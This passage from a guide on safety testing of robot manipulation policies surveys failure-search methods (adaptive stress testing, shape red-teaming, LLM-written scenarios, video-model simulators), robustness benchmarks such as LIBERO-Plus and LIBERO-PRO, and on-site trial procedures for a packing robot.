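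Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLAs on picking up one of seven objects, a task they chose because the models were good at it. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, success fell from 64.4% with a comparison method to 34.7% with the guided search. In 1,200 tests with three VLAs, another test generator, *VLAMotor* (2026), produced failure rates above 88% on every task. These rates apply to the scenes that the search selected and don't measure how often the robot fails in normal work. A supplier that reports 88% failures may simply have searched harder than a competitor that reports 5%.

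### One policy in two simulators

Kim also reports that GR00T N1.6, after further training on tasks from the LIBERO test suite, succeeded in 97.65% of trials in LIBERO's own simulator but in none of Kim's 68 industrial scenarios, which run in a different simulator. The other VLAs that Kim tried also scored zero, while a scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios. Kim concludes that success on academic benchmarks doesn't predict readiness for industrial use.

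That conclusion may well be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. All 68 of the model's failures were missed grasps, including those with standard objects in the centre of the table under normal light. One would expect such uniform failure if the model were receiving the wrong images or the software were misinterpreting its output.

Two differences in the test setup give reason to suspect this. The model takes images from two cameras, one in front and one on the wrist, but Kim describes a test system with a single camera that captures the screen. The objects and layouts also differed from those in LIBERO, although Kim says elsewhere that the environment and camera stayed the same. The scripted controller's success shows that the tasks were possible, but not that the camera images or the conversion of the model's output into movements were correct, because a scripted controller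 may need neither.

Kanwal and colleagues' result adds to the doubt, because GR00T N1.6 still picked up objects in a third simulator, even when they were searching for failures. This doesn't refute Kim, since the tasks were different and the trained version may have been too, but it shows that an unfamiliar simulator doesn't necessarily reduce the model's success to zero.

Kim works for AgentAI, a company in Seoul, and presents the tool as a check that every policy needs before deployment. The tool is open-source, but its developer still has an interest in showing that other tests are inadequate. Kim treats the trained model's lack of collisions as progress towards safety, although an arm that never grasps anything has fewer chances to collide.

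Kim could have run a control test by rebuilding one LIBERO scene in the second simulator, with the same objects and both cameras, and then changing one element at a time. If the model had failed in the copied scene, the simulator or the connecting software would have been the likely cause. If it had failed only after the objects changed, that would have revealed a weakness in the policy.

### Searching for the likeliest accident

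The searches described so far vary only the starting scene. When a robot works near people, the outcome also depends on events during the trial, such as when a hand enters the scene. Adaptive stress testing searches for the sequence of events that is most likely to end in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to test a system that warns pilots when two aircraft are on course to collide.

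A second learning system plays the opponent. At each step of the simulation, it chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the aircraft, and it receives a reward designed to make it find likely failures:

- During the run, it receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points according to how far the run was from a failure.

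Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure sequence with the highest total is the most likely one. Suppose, using illustrative probabilities, that the robot at the packing bench would cut the worker in either of two situations. In one, the worker reaches in at normal speed (0.2) just as a camera image arrives late (0.1), for a joint probability of 0.02. In the other, the worker lunges across the bench (0.001). The search would return the first, although most people would think of the lunge sooner.

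The opponent doesn't need access to the system's internal workings. Lee and colleagues had it choose the seeds that start the simulator's random number generator, so anyone can replay a failure exactly by entering the same seeds. If these seeds also controlled a robot policy's random draws, the search could find failures caused by those draws as well as by the robot's surroundings.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The researchers had chosen starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not an accident rate. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, all the aircraft received the same instruction to climb, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers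 already knew of this problem, which is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses.

In other, less realistic cases, simulated pilots first flew in the opposite direction to the warning or swerved vertically towards an aircraft they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden swerves even less likely than their probability model suggested, partly because the simulation left out the early alerts that real pilots receive. "Likeliest" therefore means likeliest according to the model of disturbances. For the packing robot, the retailer's week of observing manual packing could supply part of that model, if the retailer also recorded how fast the worker reaches in.

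The method also needs a simulator with realistic camera images. If the search finds no failures, this does not prove that none exist, because the search may have stopped too early.

A variant of the method searches for situations where one version of a system fails and another does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare the new warning system with the old one. They ran 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best sequences from each encounter. They found 28 sequences where only the new system allowed a near-collision and 39 where only the old one did. A robot supplier could run the same comparison before every update to find objects that the old policy handled safely and the new one does not.

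Some failures that a search finds may be unavoidable. If a worker drops a hand straight onto a moving blade, no policy could stop the arm in time. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) count a failure against the policy only if different actions would have guaranteed safety. They then work backwards through the run to find the decision that turned a safe situation into one that no policy could reliably keep safe.

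The method needs a model of every possible outcome of every action, which nobody has for a packing bench. A tester can approximate its last step by repeating the failed trial with a dummy hand and stopping the arm a little earlier each time. For example, suppose stopping the arm 0.3 seconds before contact is too late, but stopping it 0.6 seconds before contact is early enough. The dangerous decision then fell between those two moments. The supplier can investigate that short stretch of the run, and the integrator knows how much warning a protective stop would need.

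### Changing the shape of the objects

Red teaming means searching for situations where a system behaves badly. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to object shapes. Related methods instead alter the images or video that a policy receives.

One search method starts with a 3D computer model of an object that the robot handles well. A vision-language model, or a person, picks points on the surface to pull or push and others to hold in place. A program then creates many slightly deformed versions, runs the policy on each in simulation, keeps those with the lowest success rates and deforms them again. The method needs the 3D model, a simulator and a copy of the policy that it can run, but no access to the policy's parameters.

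Goel and colleagues tried this on 22 household objects with a system that learns where to grasp. Success fell by an average of 76% relative to the original shapes, and by 58% when they limited how far the points could move. Random changes to the points that the vision-language model had picked caused a 65% drop, so changing the shape at all accounted for much of the effect, and the guided search added the rest.

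They then printed four of the shapes and tested them on real arms:

| Task | Original shape | Altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 90% success | 22.5% with one shape, 55% with another |
| Grasp a mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Grasp a screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

These drops are too large to be chance, given 40 trials for each altered plug and 20 for each altered object in the grasping tests, so at least some weaknesses found in simulation are real. But none of these systems was a VLA, and testing a VLA that relies on cameras would also require realistic images of the altered object. The simulator only approximates friction and contact, and the search doesn't explain why a shape causes failure. The search also varies only shape, so it can't find other causes of danger, such as a jar whose glass may be dangerous because it is wet.

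Whether the shapes are realistic depends on the site. The vision-language model had to favour plausible changes, but it had no information about which jars the retailer might stock next year. Somebody from purchasing should pick out the altered shapes that a manufacturer might sell. If the integrator prints them, it should also print the original shape, so that a failure caused by slippery plastic isn't blamed on the geometry.

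The supplier can use such shapes for further training. After Goel and colleagues did this in simulation, success with the two altered plugs rose to 90% and 82.5%, and the original plug still worked about as well as before. This is encouraging for a policy with one narrow task, but Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails in larger systems and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. If the supplier says it has added a shape to the training data, the retailer should therefore repeat the trials rather than assume the problem is fixed.

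### Language models that write tests

The methods above vary numbers or shapes that someone chose in advance, but a language model can generate whole situations from a written description. Hodge and colleagues at the University of York built such a system to run on a single laptop, so confidential site information stays in-house.

Hodge and colleagues used two different language models to generate scenarios, because a single model tended to approve its own. The first model receives descriptions of the surroundings, the robot and its safety requirements, and writes four scenarios at a time. The second criticises them, and the first revises them. Ordinary software then checks the format, and a simulator runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or completes less than three-quarters of the task on average, the system writes variations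 of that scenario. Otherwise, it writes new scenarios.

Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. They compared scenarios from their system, which uses language models, with scenarios from two random generators, one that placed one to ten obstacles and one that placed five to ten. Each method produced 512 scenarios, for a total of 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with the first random generator and 79.6% with the second. It succeeded less often and collided more often in the scenarios from the language models.

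The comparison is not entirely fair to the random generators. The language models usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, so their scenarios may have been harder simply because they were fuller. A random generator that always used ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a better baseline. The random layouts also covered the room more evenly, and one of them led to an extremely bad result by chance, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both random generators and language models.

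A language model's predictions about how a scenario will turn out have to be tested by running it, just as a person's would. A dense cluster of obstacles around the robot's starting point caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. The language model then generated a version that its output described as more reliable. Collisions fell to 89, but runs in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 15. Another layout was predicted to be difficult because obstacles blocked the most direct routes, but the robot completed all 50 runs without a collision.

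The system needs a simulator and a good description of the operating domain, but not access to the robot's parameters. It can't propose a danger that depends on something missing from that description. All the obstacles stood still, so the results don't show how well it would invent movements of a worker's hand. However, the scenarios are readable, so a supervisor can reject an unrealistic one before anyone spends time on it. A retailer without a simulator could therefore use the writing and criticism steps and test the best suggestions at the bench.

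### A search without a simulator

Most users will have neither a simulator nor a copy of the policy that they can run outside the robot, but they do have the real bench, real goods and people who know the work. The retailer could search for edge cases in the following way, with everyone out of the arms' reach, a dummy hand in place of the worker's, and blunt scissors that look like the usual ones.

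1. **Repeat something that should work.** The tester begins with a few set-ups that the supplier has already demonstrated. If the robot fails these too, a camera may be out of position or the software may be wrong, and further searching would be a waste of time.
2. **Ask the people who do the job.** "What could go wrong?" usually produces dramatic answers. "What did you have to straighten, pick up or put back this week?" produces more useful ones. The packer may know that a bent carton flap catches on sleeves, and the person who fills the tray may admit to stacking jars when in a hurry.
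3. **Let them try to defeat the robot.** Each person gets half an hour to arrange awkward trays. People who didn't choose the robot and won't get the blame for its failures are likely to try hardest.
4. **Close in on the boundary.** If the robot handles two jars that are 8 centimetres apart but not two that touch, the tester tries 4 centimetres, then 2 or 6 depending on the result. Each distance needs several runs.
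5. **Change one thing about every failure and near miss.** The tester moves the jar, turns it, swaps the label or changes the light. If the danger disappears, the last change is a clue to the triggering condition.
6. **Combine findings.** Two harmless oddities, such as a bent flap and a late hand, may be dangerous together.

The third and fourth steps use ideas from the automated searches on a much smaller scale. Closing in on a boundary still has the weakness of assuming that the behaviour changes only once between the two ends. The robot might handle jars at 8 and 4 centimetres but fail at 6, where the gap is just wide enough for it to try to reach in. A few trials in the middle of an apparently safe range are an easy way to check for this.

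Operators' knowledge is useful even when a simulator is available. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) combines adaptive stress testing with critical situations identified by experts, so the computer doesn't have to discover everything itself. But operators know how packing goes wrong when people do it, so they will miss failures that only a robot would produce. The retailer therefore also needs a record of what the robot does.

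The retailer can keep a near-miss log during staged trials and supervised work. The packer presses a button whenever something looks wrong, and the system saves the last 30 seconds of video with the order line and the policy version. The log should include hesitations, second attempts at a grasp, objects that nearly fell and blades that came close to the hand. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety issue even if nobody gets hurt, since "getting lucky doesn't scale". The retailer must not count entries against the packer or the shift, or people will stop pressing the button.

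The cases from this routine are realistic because they happened with real objects on the real bench. The main weakness is the small number of trials. A team that runs 60 staged trials a day would need more than a year of working days to match the 20,000 runs in the first stage of Kim's search. The routine will also miss rare combinations that neither the staff nor the daily work happens to produce.

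### When to stop looking

No search can show that it has found every kind of failure, but the failures already seen can help estimate what remains. The Good-Turing estimate does this using the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose the retailer runs 500 trials and sorts the failures into kinds, such as "jar slips during lifting" and "scissors turn in the gripper". Some kinds occur many times, and 12 occur once each. The estimated chance that the next trial will show a new kind is then:

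12 / 500 = 2.4%

Of the 500 trials, 12 showed a kind of failure that was absent from the other 499, assuming that no trial showed two such kinds. Any of the trials could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last trial would show a new kind of failure is about 2.4%. The chance for the next trial should be about the same.

The estimate works even when most kinds of surprise remain unseen. In the long-tail example, five of the 10,000 different surprises appeared in 500 orders. Five divided by 500 is 1%, which is the true rate of surprises.

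At a 2.4% chance per order, the robot would show a new kind of failure after 42 orders on average, and the chance of at least one in the next 100 orders would be 91% (1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰). The retailer could decide in advance to continue testing until the estimate falls below a limit such as 0.5%, which would allow at most two kinds of failure that occurred exactly once in 500 trials. With such small counts the estimate is rough, and when it is 2.4%, the true chance could easily be 1% or 4%. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, but a new kind could still occur.

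The result also depends on how the retailer defines a kind of failure. If it splits "jar slips" by the colour of the label, more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. The team should agree on the categories before the trials. It should also calculate a separate figure for safety failures, because a new way to drop a sponge matters much less than a new way to cut someone. The estimate covers only how likely new kinds of failure are to appear, not how often the robot fails overall.

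Most importantly, the estimate holds only if the trials are a random sample of real use. It relies on the next order being interchangeable with the previous trials, which is not the case when the trials come from a deliberate search. If a tester repeats one awkward set-up 500 times and sees the same two kinds of failure repeatedly, no kind will have occurred just once. The estimate will then be zero, although the tester has learned nothing about the rest of the work. A tester who tries a different bizarre arrangement every time may get a very high estimate, even if none of those arrangements would occur in service.

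The retailer therefore needs two sets of trials with separate records. For the random set, it can draw 500 order lines from a full year of orders, so that December is included, and have the usual person fill the tray in the usual way. The dummy hand should enter as often as the packer's hand did during the recorded week of manual packing, and at the same moments. 500 consecutive orders from one afternoon would not be enough, because they would share the same light, delivery of jars and person at the tray.

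Failures from the deliberate search go into the safety case and back to the supplier, but not into the calculation. If the supplier then changes the policy, the count of random trials has to start again, because the earlier trials tested the old policy.

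## How can behaviour be predicted when the surroundings change?

A new bench, jar or lamp can change how a learned policy behaves, and people are bad at guessing which changes will matter. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm at Google DeepMind that learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects, positions and clutter. It succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions. Success fell to about 10% when the researchers changed the height of the table, but stayed about the same when a person stood closer to the table than in the demonstrations.

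A new table height alters every grasp, whereas adding a person to the scene doesn't change the movement needed to grasp a toy. Most people would probably have predicted that the person would have the larger effect, because a slightly higher table is harder to notice. The result with the person covers only whether the arm grasped the object, so it doesn't show that the arm kept a safe distance.

### Sorting the changes

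*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes into three kinds. A visual change alters the camera images, a semantic change alters the instruction, and a behavioural change means an expert would have to move the robot differently. A change can be of more than one kind, which gives seven combinations. The paper divides these into 22 narrower types.

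| Kind of change | Example at the packing bench |
|---|---|
| Visual | Brown padding instead of white, or a camera that someone has knocked |
| Semantic | "Scissors, one pair" instead of "one pair of scissors" |
| Behavioural | A heavier jar that looks the same |
| Visual and behavioural | A tray in a new place, a jar of a new shape, or a higher packing surface |
| Semantic and behavioural | An order for sponges instead of jars, with the same goods in the tray |
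| Visual and semantic | A blue sponge replaces a red one, and the order line names the new colour |
| All three | A product that is new to the list |

Gao and colleagues tested several VLAs on a real robot arm in 885 trials, with 55 changes to four basic tasks. The models generally performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that required a new movement, but moving the camera was an exception. Although the correct movement stays the same, every object appears in a different part of the image, so a policy that has learned to link image positions to arm movements may reach for the wrong place.

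Models that performed well under one visual change tended to perform well under others, with an average correlation of 0.84. The average correlation between different kinds of change was only 0.02. The study compared few models, so these figures are rough, but a supplier's good results in dim light are clearly weak evidence of how its model will perform with a higher packing surface. For purely semantic changes, the correlation between one change and another was also close to zero, so success with reworded orders is a poor predictor of success with misspelt ones.

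Gao and colleagues suggest giving semantic changes a lower priority if a robot receives only a limited set of instructions. The retailer can give rewording a lower priority because its order lines have a fixed format, but it can't do the same for orders that name different goods, because those arrive all day.

### What high benchmark scores hide

Developers of VLAs usually report how well their models do on LIBERO, the suite of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. They built a version with larger changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the original scored as low as 0% when the objects moved or the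 task changed.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a robot can repeat a remembered movement instead of responding to the scene or the instruction. When they asked for a bottle of salad dressing that they had removed, the gripper still went to the bottle's usual place and closed on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement as before. At a packing bench, a robot that reaches for a remembered position could close its gripper on whatever is there, including a person's hand.

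*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one factor at a time. The table gives success rates for two of them.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
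| Position of the main camera | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% |

A wrist camera helped a great deal when the main camera moved. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 16.8% of trials. The packing robot has a camera on each wrist, which may give it some protection if somebody knocks the camera above the bench. Fei and colleagues did not move the wrist cameras, so their results don't show what would happen if one came loose.

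The fairly good scores for new wording may not mean that the model was following the instructions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. The model had apparently learned which movement went with which scene, so the wording hardly mattered.

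Extra training on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations helped with some changes much more than others. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting position. A supplier that says it has retrained a policy "for robustness" should therefore give results for each kind of change.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

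The best models of late 2026 handle most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus well. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo et al., 2026) reports 99.4% on LIBERO, 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO, the highest scores in the paper's comparison. Other recent models are less robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a model whose score fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a model that still had trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene.

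The LIBERO-PRO average hides the most important differences. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports an average of 57.9% for its model, PatchWAM. The model scored 98.4% on the unchanged tasks, 96.8% with reworded instructions and 80.8% with altered objects, but only 8.8% with moved objects and 5.0% with a different task. CogACT2's average of 63.2% covers only the four kinds of change, not the unchanged tasks. If it scored 95% on both reworded instructions and altered objects, it would average about 31% on moved objects and different tasks.

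Published averages for the same model also vary. Liang and colleagues list π0.5 at 58.6% on LIBERO-PRO, while *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 53.3%. A buyer should compare models only within one set of results.

*HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) also give separate figures for the two hardest changes:

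| Policy | Objects moved | Different task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| PatchWAM | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| *HABILIS Brain 0* | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| *Video Prediction Policy 2* | 42.3% | 47.8% |
| Tang and colleagues' reasoning model | 57.5% | 57.4% |

Unlike an ordinary VLA, the last model reasons in words before every move, and it learned by trial and error in simulation without any demonstrations. It succeeded in 74.4% of the original LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% for π0.5, but its success rate fell by about 17 percentage points under each of these changes, while π0.5's fell by 76 and 96. This is good evidence that a policy can do more than repeat familiar movements.

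Reasoning slows the robot. On a fast data-centre processor, each round takes about 4.3 seconds on average, and occasionally more than half a minute. The controller then completes the whole move before the model receives new images, so, as with an ordinary VLA's chunks, the model cannot respond to a person who approaches during the move. A retailer that chose such a robot for its adaptability would depend even more on a separate safety function to stop the arm.

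### Predicting success from edited pictures

A benchmark can show which kinds of change usually cause trouble, but the retailer needs a prediction for its own policy. RoboART, the method that Majumdar and colleagues developed, makes one without running the robot in the new conditions. It has six steps:

1. **Choose the changes**, such as blue light or a higher table.
2. **Edit real images.** An image generator alters pictures that the robot's cameras took at the start of ordinary runs. It produces four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the most accurate one or rejects them all.
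3. **Feed the edited images to the policy and read its internal representation.** Partway through its calculation, the network condenses the input into a list of numbers. In one of the policies tested, the list had 512 numbers.
4. **Measure how unfamiliar each image is.** The software compares its list with the lists for training images and averages the distances to the closest few.
5. **Set a threshold** with ordinary images that the supplier kept out of training. The share of ordinary images above the threshold should match the policy's known failure rate.
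6. **Count the edited images above the threshold.** This share is the anomaly rate, and the predicted success rate is one minus the anomaly rate.

The distance in step 4 depends on the angle between two lists. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.04, where each 5 is the length of a list as a vector, √(3² + 4²). Lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

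Suppose the packing robot completes 80% of its orders and the supplier has nine ordinary images for setting the threshold (all numbers here are illustrative). The supplier adds one to the number of images and multiplies the result by the success rate, which gives (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The threshold is then the eighth-smallest distance, which is 0.08 in the table.

| Images | Distances | Above 0.08 | Predicted success |
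|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, **0.08**, 0.11 | 1 of 9 | – |
| Person in the background | 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12 | 2 of 10 | 80% |
| Higher packing surface | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.21 | 8 of 10 | 20% |

The rule comes from a technique called conformal prediction. Nine distances divide the scale into ten gaps, and the distance for a new ordinary image is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the gaps lie above the eighth distance, so a new ordinary image has a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold, the same as the robot's failure rate.

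This reasoning guarantees only how often ordinary images will exceed the threshold. The robot may still succeed when an image is unfamiliar to the network, or fail when it is familiar, so only experiments can show whether unfamiliarity predicts failure.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm. They tested two policies under twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a nearby person and a new table height. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The rank correlations, which measure how well the method ordered the changes by difficulty, were 0.8 and 0.7.

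The paper describes an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of about 20 trials per change. That seems generous, because chance variation in 20 trials would produce an average error of at most about 0.09 if the predictions were perfect. The first policy's result is therefore close to the best the experiment could have shown, but the second policy's error is about twice what chance would explain.

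Either error is far too large for a claim about rare injuries. If a robot broke a safety rule in 1% of trials, a prediction that could be wrong by 10 percentage points would be useless as evidence. RoboART predicts only whether the robot completes its task, not whether it does so safely. Its rankings are still useful for deciding which changes to test first.

Predictions can also guide further training. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations, roughly an hour's work, for each of the three changes predicted to reduce success the most: blue light, a blue table and a new table height. After retraining, success under those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold with other light and table colours, for which they had collected no new data. The experiment did not include a policy retrained on the same number of demonstrations of randomly chosen changes,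 so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of changes.

RoboART can't detect a change that the cameras don't show, such as a heavier jar. The edited images also contain errors. New lighting leaves the old shadows in place, and an added object may have a different shape in each camera's picture. Because the method examines only the first moment of a run, it can't predict what the robot will do if a hand enters later. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on two policies that grasp objects, and neither was a VLA.

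Calculating the distances requires access to the network, so the retailer would have to ask the supplier to do it. But the retailer can provide real images instead of edited ones. Once the arms and cameras are in position at a new bench, the retailer can photograph 100 trays through the robot's cameras before the robot moves. Real images avoid false shadows and mismatched views, but they don't guarantee a better prediction. In a test with about 20 real images per change, Majumdar and colleagues' average errors were 0.20 and 0.21.

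### Running the policy inside a generated video

A video model can show how a whole run might unfold, beyond the first image. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) retrained Google's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. The retrained model uses the current images and the robot's planned positions to generate the next images for all four of the robot's cameras. The policy uses these to plan its next movements, the model generates more video, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

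To test a new situation, the researchers edit the overhead camera's image and use another version of the model to generate matching views for the other cameras. Unlike a conventional simulator, this method doesn't require a 3D model of the scene. They checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials with a real two-armed robot, using five tasks and eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy.

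For the best version, they compared four kinds of change: a coloured cloth behind the objects, small unfamiliar toys, large unfamiliar toys, and a new object that the robot had to handle. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, which is encouraging but based on only a handful of conditions. The predicted success rates were consistently too low, so a supplier should not quote them as measurements. Whether a few real trials can correct such figures is a statistical question, to be considered along with the choice of sample size.

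The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which was more familiar. A retailer could learn more from this failure than from a success rate, because reaching for the wrong object can create dangers that missing an object does not.

Choromanski and colleagues then used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model proposed scenes and instructions, and another step kept only those that contained a hazard, involved some ambiguity and required both the image and the instruction to recognise the danger. Two of the resulting videos showed unsafe behaviour that the researchers later reproduced with real props:

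- Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot moved its gripper to the block and touched a person's hand.
- Told to close a laptop, the robot closed it on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen.

These examples show that the method can find real dangers without putting anyone at risk. Choromanski and colleagues present selected cases and give no rates, so readers can't tell from these cases how many dangers the method misses or how many of its alarms are false.

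The simulator is also weakest at modelling contact, especially with small objects, which is where a packing robot most needs accuracy. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Predicting a slipping jar or a loose scissors sleeve depends on getting this kind of contact right. Eight seconds of simulation might cover one movement from the tray to the carton, but not a whole order.

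### Steering the video towards a bad outcome

A video model can predict many different outcomes from the same starting image and robot movements. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans, the beans spill in some videos and stay in the bag in others. A tester who generates only a few videos may never see the spill.

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches the futures a video model can generate for a bad outcome that the tester describes in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". The model generates each video from a large set of random numbers, which determine the future it shows. A vision-language model scores how well the video matches the description, and the software adjusts the random numbers to raise the score. A second score keeps the numbers statistically similar to ordinary random ones, because otherwise the video model may produce an accident that could not happen.

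Seo and colleagues tested this on 100 recorded failures of a robot arm. Steering the video revealed 94% of them, compared with 54% for ordinary generated videos. The false alarm rate matters too, because a method that always predicted failure would have revealed 100%. The evidence on false alarms is more limited but favourable. With a simulated car whose true behaviour they knew, the method found most possible failures and raised few false alarms, though it raised many without the second score. In the robot videos, it produced a spill from an open coffee bag but not from a closed one.

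The results also determined how much each demonstration counted in training. Those that still succeeded in the steered videos counted ten times as much as those that failed. This favours movements with a margin for error, such as lowering a bag close to the table before releasing it. The success rate of π0.5 rose from 39% to 71% across six tasks.

The method can find only outcomes that the video model has learned to produce. Seo and colleagues could not steer a driving model to show a collision when it had not been trained on any. A model trained on ordinary packing videos might never show a blade cutting a hand, however dangerous the movement. Each video also takes several minutes to generate, and a badly worded description can misdirect the search.

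### Changing one thing at a time on site

RoboART, the Veo simulator and StressDream all require a copy of the policy. A user who has only the robot can still learn a lot by changing one thing at a time, keeping people out of reach and using blunt scissors and a dummy hand.

Three quick checks, adapted from Zhou and colleagues' experiments, show whether the robot relies on remembered positions:

- **Swap two products in the tray.** The robot should follow the product to its new place.
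- **Remove the product that the order names.** The robot should stop or report the problem. If it reaches into the empty space, the tester should repeat the trial with the dummy hand there.
- **Keep the tray the same and change the order.** The robot should pick up different goods.

The tester can then work through the differences the robot is likely to meet. Each series needs a control, which is the normal set-up. The tester should repeat the control at the start and end of the day, in case a camera has shifted or the gripper pads have become dirty. Between changes, the tester should restore the normal set-up and run one familiar trial.

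Changing only one thing takes some care. Raising the tray on a wooden board changes the colour of the surface as well as its height, so the board needs the same covering as the bench. To test a hidden change, such as a heavier product, the tester can add weight inside an opaque container without changing how it looks. As in other tests, each trial gets both a task result and a safety result.

Single changes don't reveal how two changes act together. If the effects were independent, the success rate with both would be:

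success with A × success with B / success with neither

Fei and colleagues measured OpenVLA-OFT's success rate as 59.7% with a moved camera, 77.1% with a new layout and 97.1% with neither. If the two effects were independent, the success rate with both changes would be about 47%. When they tested pairs of changes, the results were consistently worse than expected from independent effects. A user therefore can't approve two changes separately and assume that the combination is safe.

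Six changes form 15 pairs, and most users won't have time to test every pair thoroughly. The pairs to test first are those that occur in normal work and include a change that has already caused a near miss. Pairs that could cause severe injury also deserve priority, even if each change looked harmless alone.

### Moving the packing robot to a second bench

Suppose the retailer wants to move the robot to a second bench. The operating domain covers only the first, so the existing safety case doesn't apply there yet. The retailer begins by measuring everything the cameras show or the arms touch, and finds five differences.

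The height of the bench is not one of them, because the arms stand on the bench and a higher bench would lift the arms and the goods together. But the second bench has a roller track under the tray and carton, which raises both by 4 centimetres relative to the arms. This is the kind of change that caused the large drop at Google DeepMind, although someone comparing the benches might notice the different colour first.

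The retailer recreates each difference separately at the first bench and runs 20 trials. In every trial, the robot carries blunt scissors past the dummy hand. All the results are illustrative.

| Difference | Kind of change | Orders packed | Trials with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| Grey surface instead of white | Visual | 17 of 20 | 0 |
| Daylight from the left | Visual | 16 of 20 | 0 |
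| Tray 10 cm further back | Visual and behavioural | 13 of 20 | 1 |
| Main camera tilted by 3 degrees | Visual (viewpoint) | 11 of 20 | 1 |
| Tray and carton 4 cm higher | Visual and behavioural | 5 of 20 | 4 |

The differences between 18, 17 and 16 could easily be due to chance, and 20 trials without a violation don't prove that a change is safe. The result for the raised tray and carton is clear enough to act on, because the robot packed far fewer orders and broke a safety rule in four trials.

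The cheapest remedy is to remove the differences. The retailer can sink the roller track into the bench, use a template to set the camera's angle, mark the correct place for the tray and put a blind over the window. The Siemens team in Erlangen did something similar when it added light panels and fixtures. The only remaining difference would be the grey surface, which the retailer could cover with a white mat.

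If the track has to stay, the supplier can record demonstrations with the tray and carton at the new height and retrain the policy. The retailer then has to repeat its trials with the new version. If the robot will ever return to the first bench, the retailer also has to repeat the trials at the original height, because retraining may have changed how the robot behaves there.

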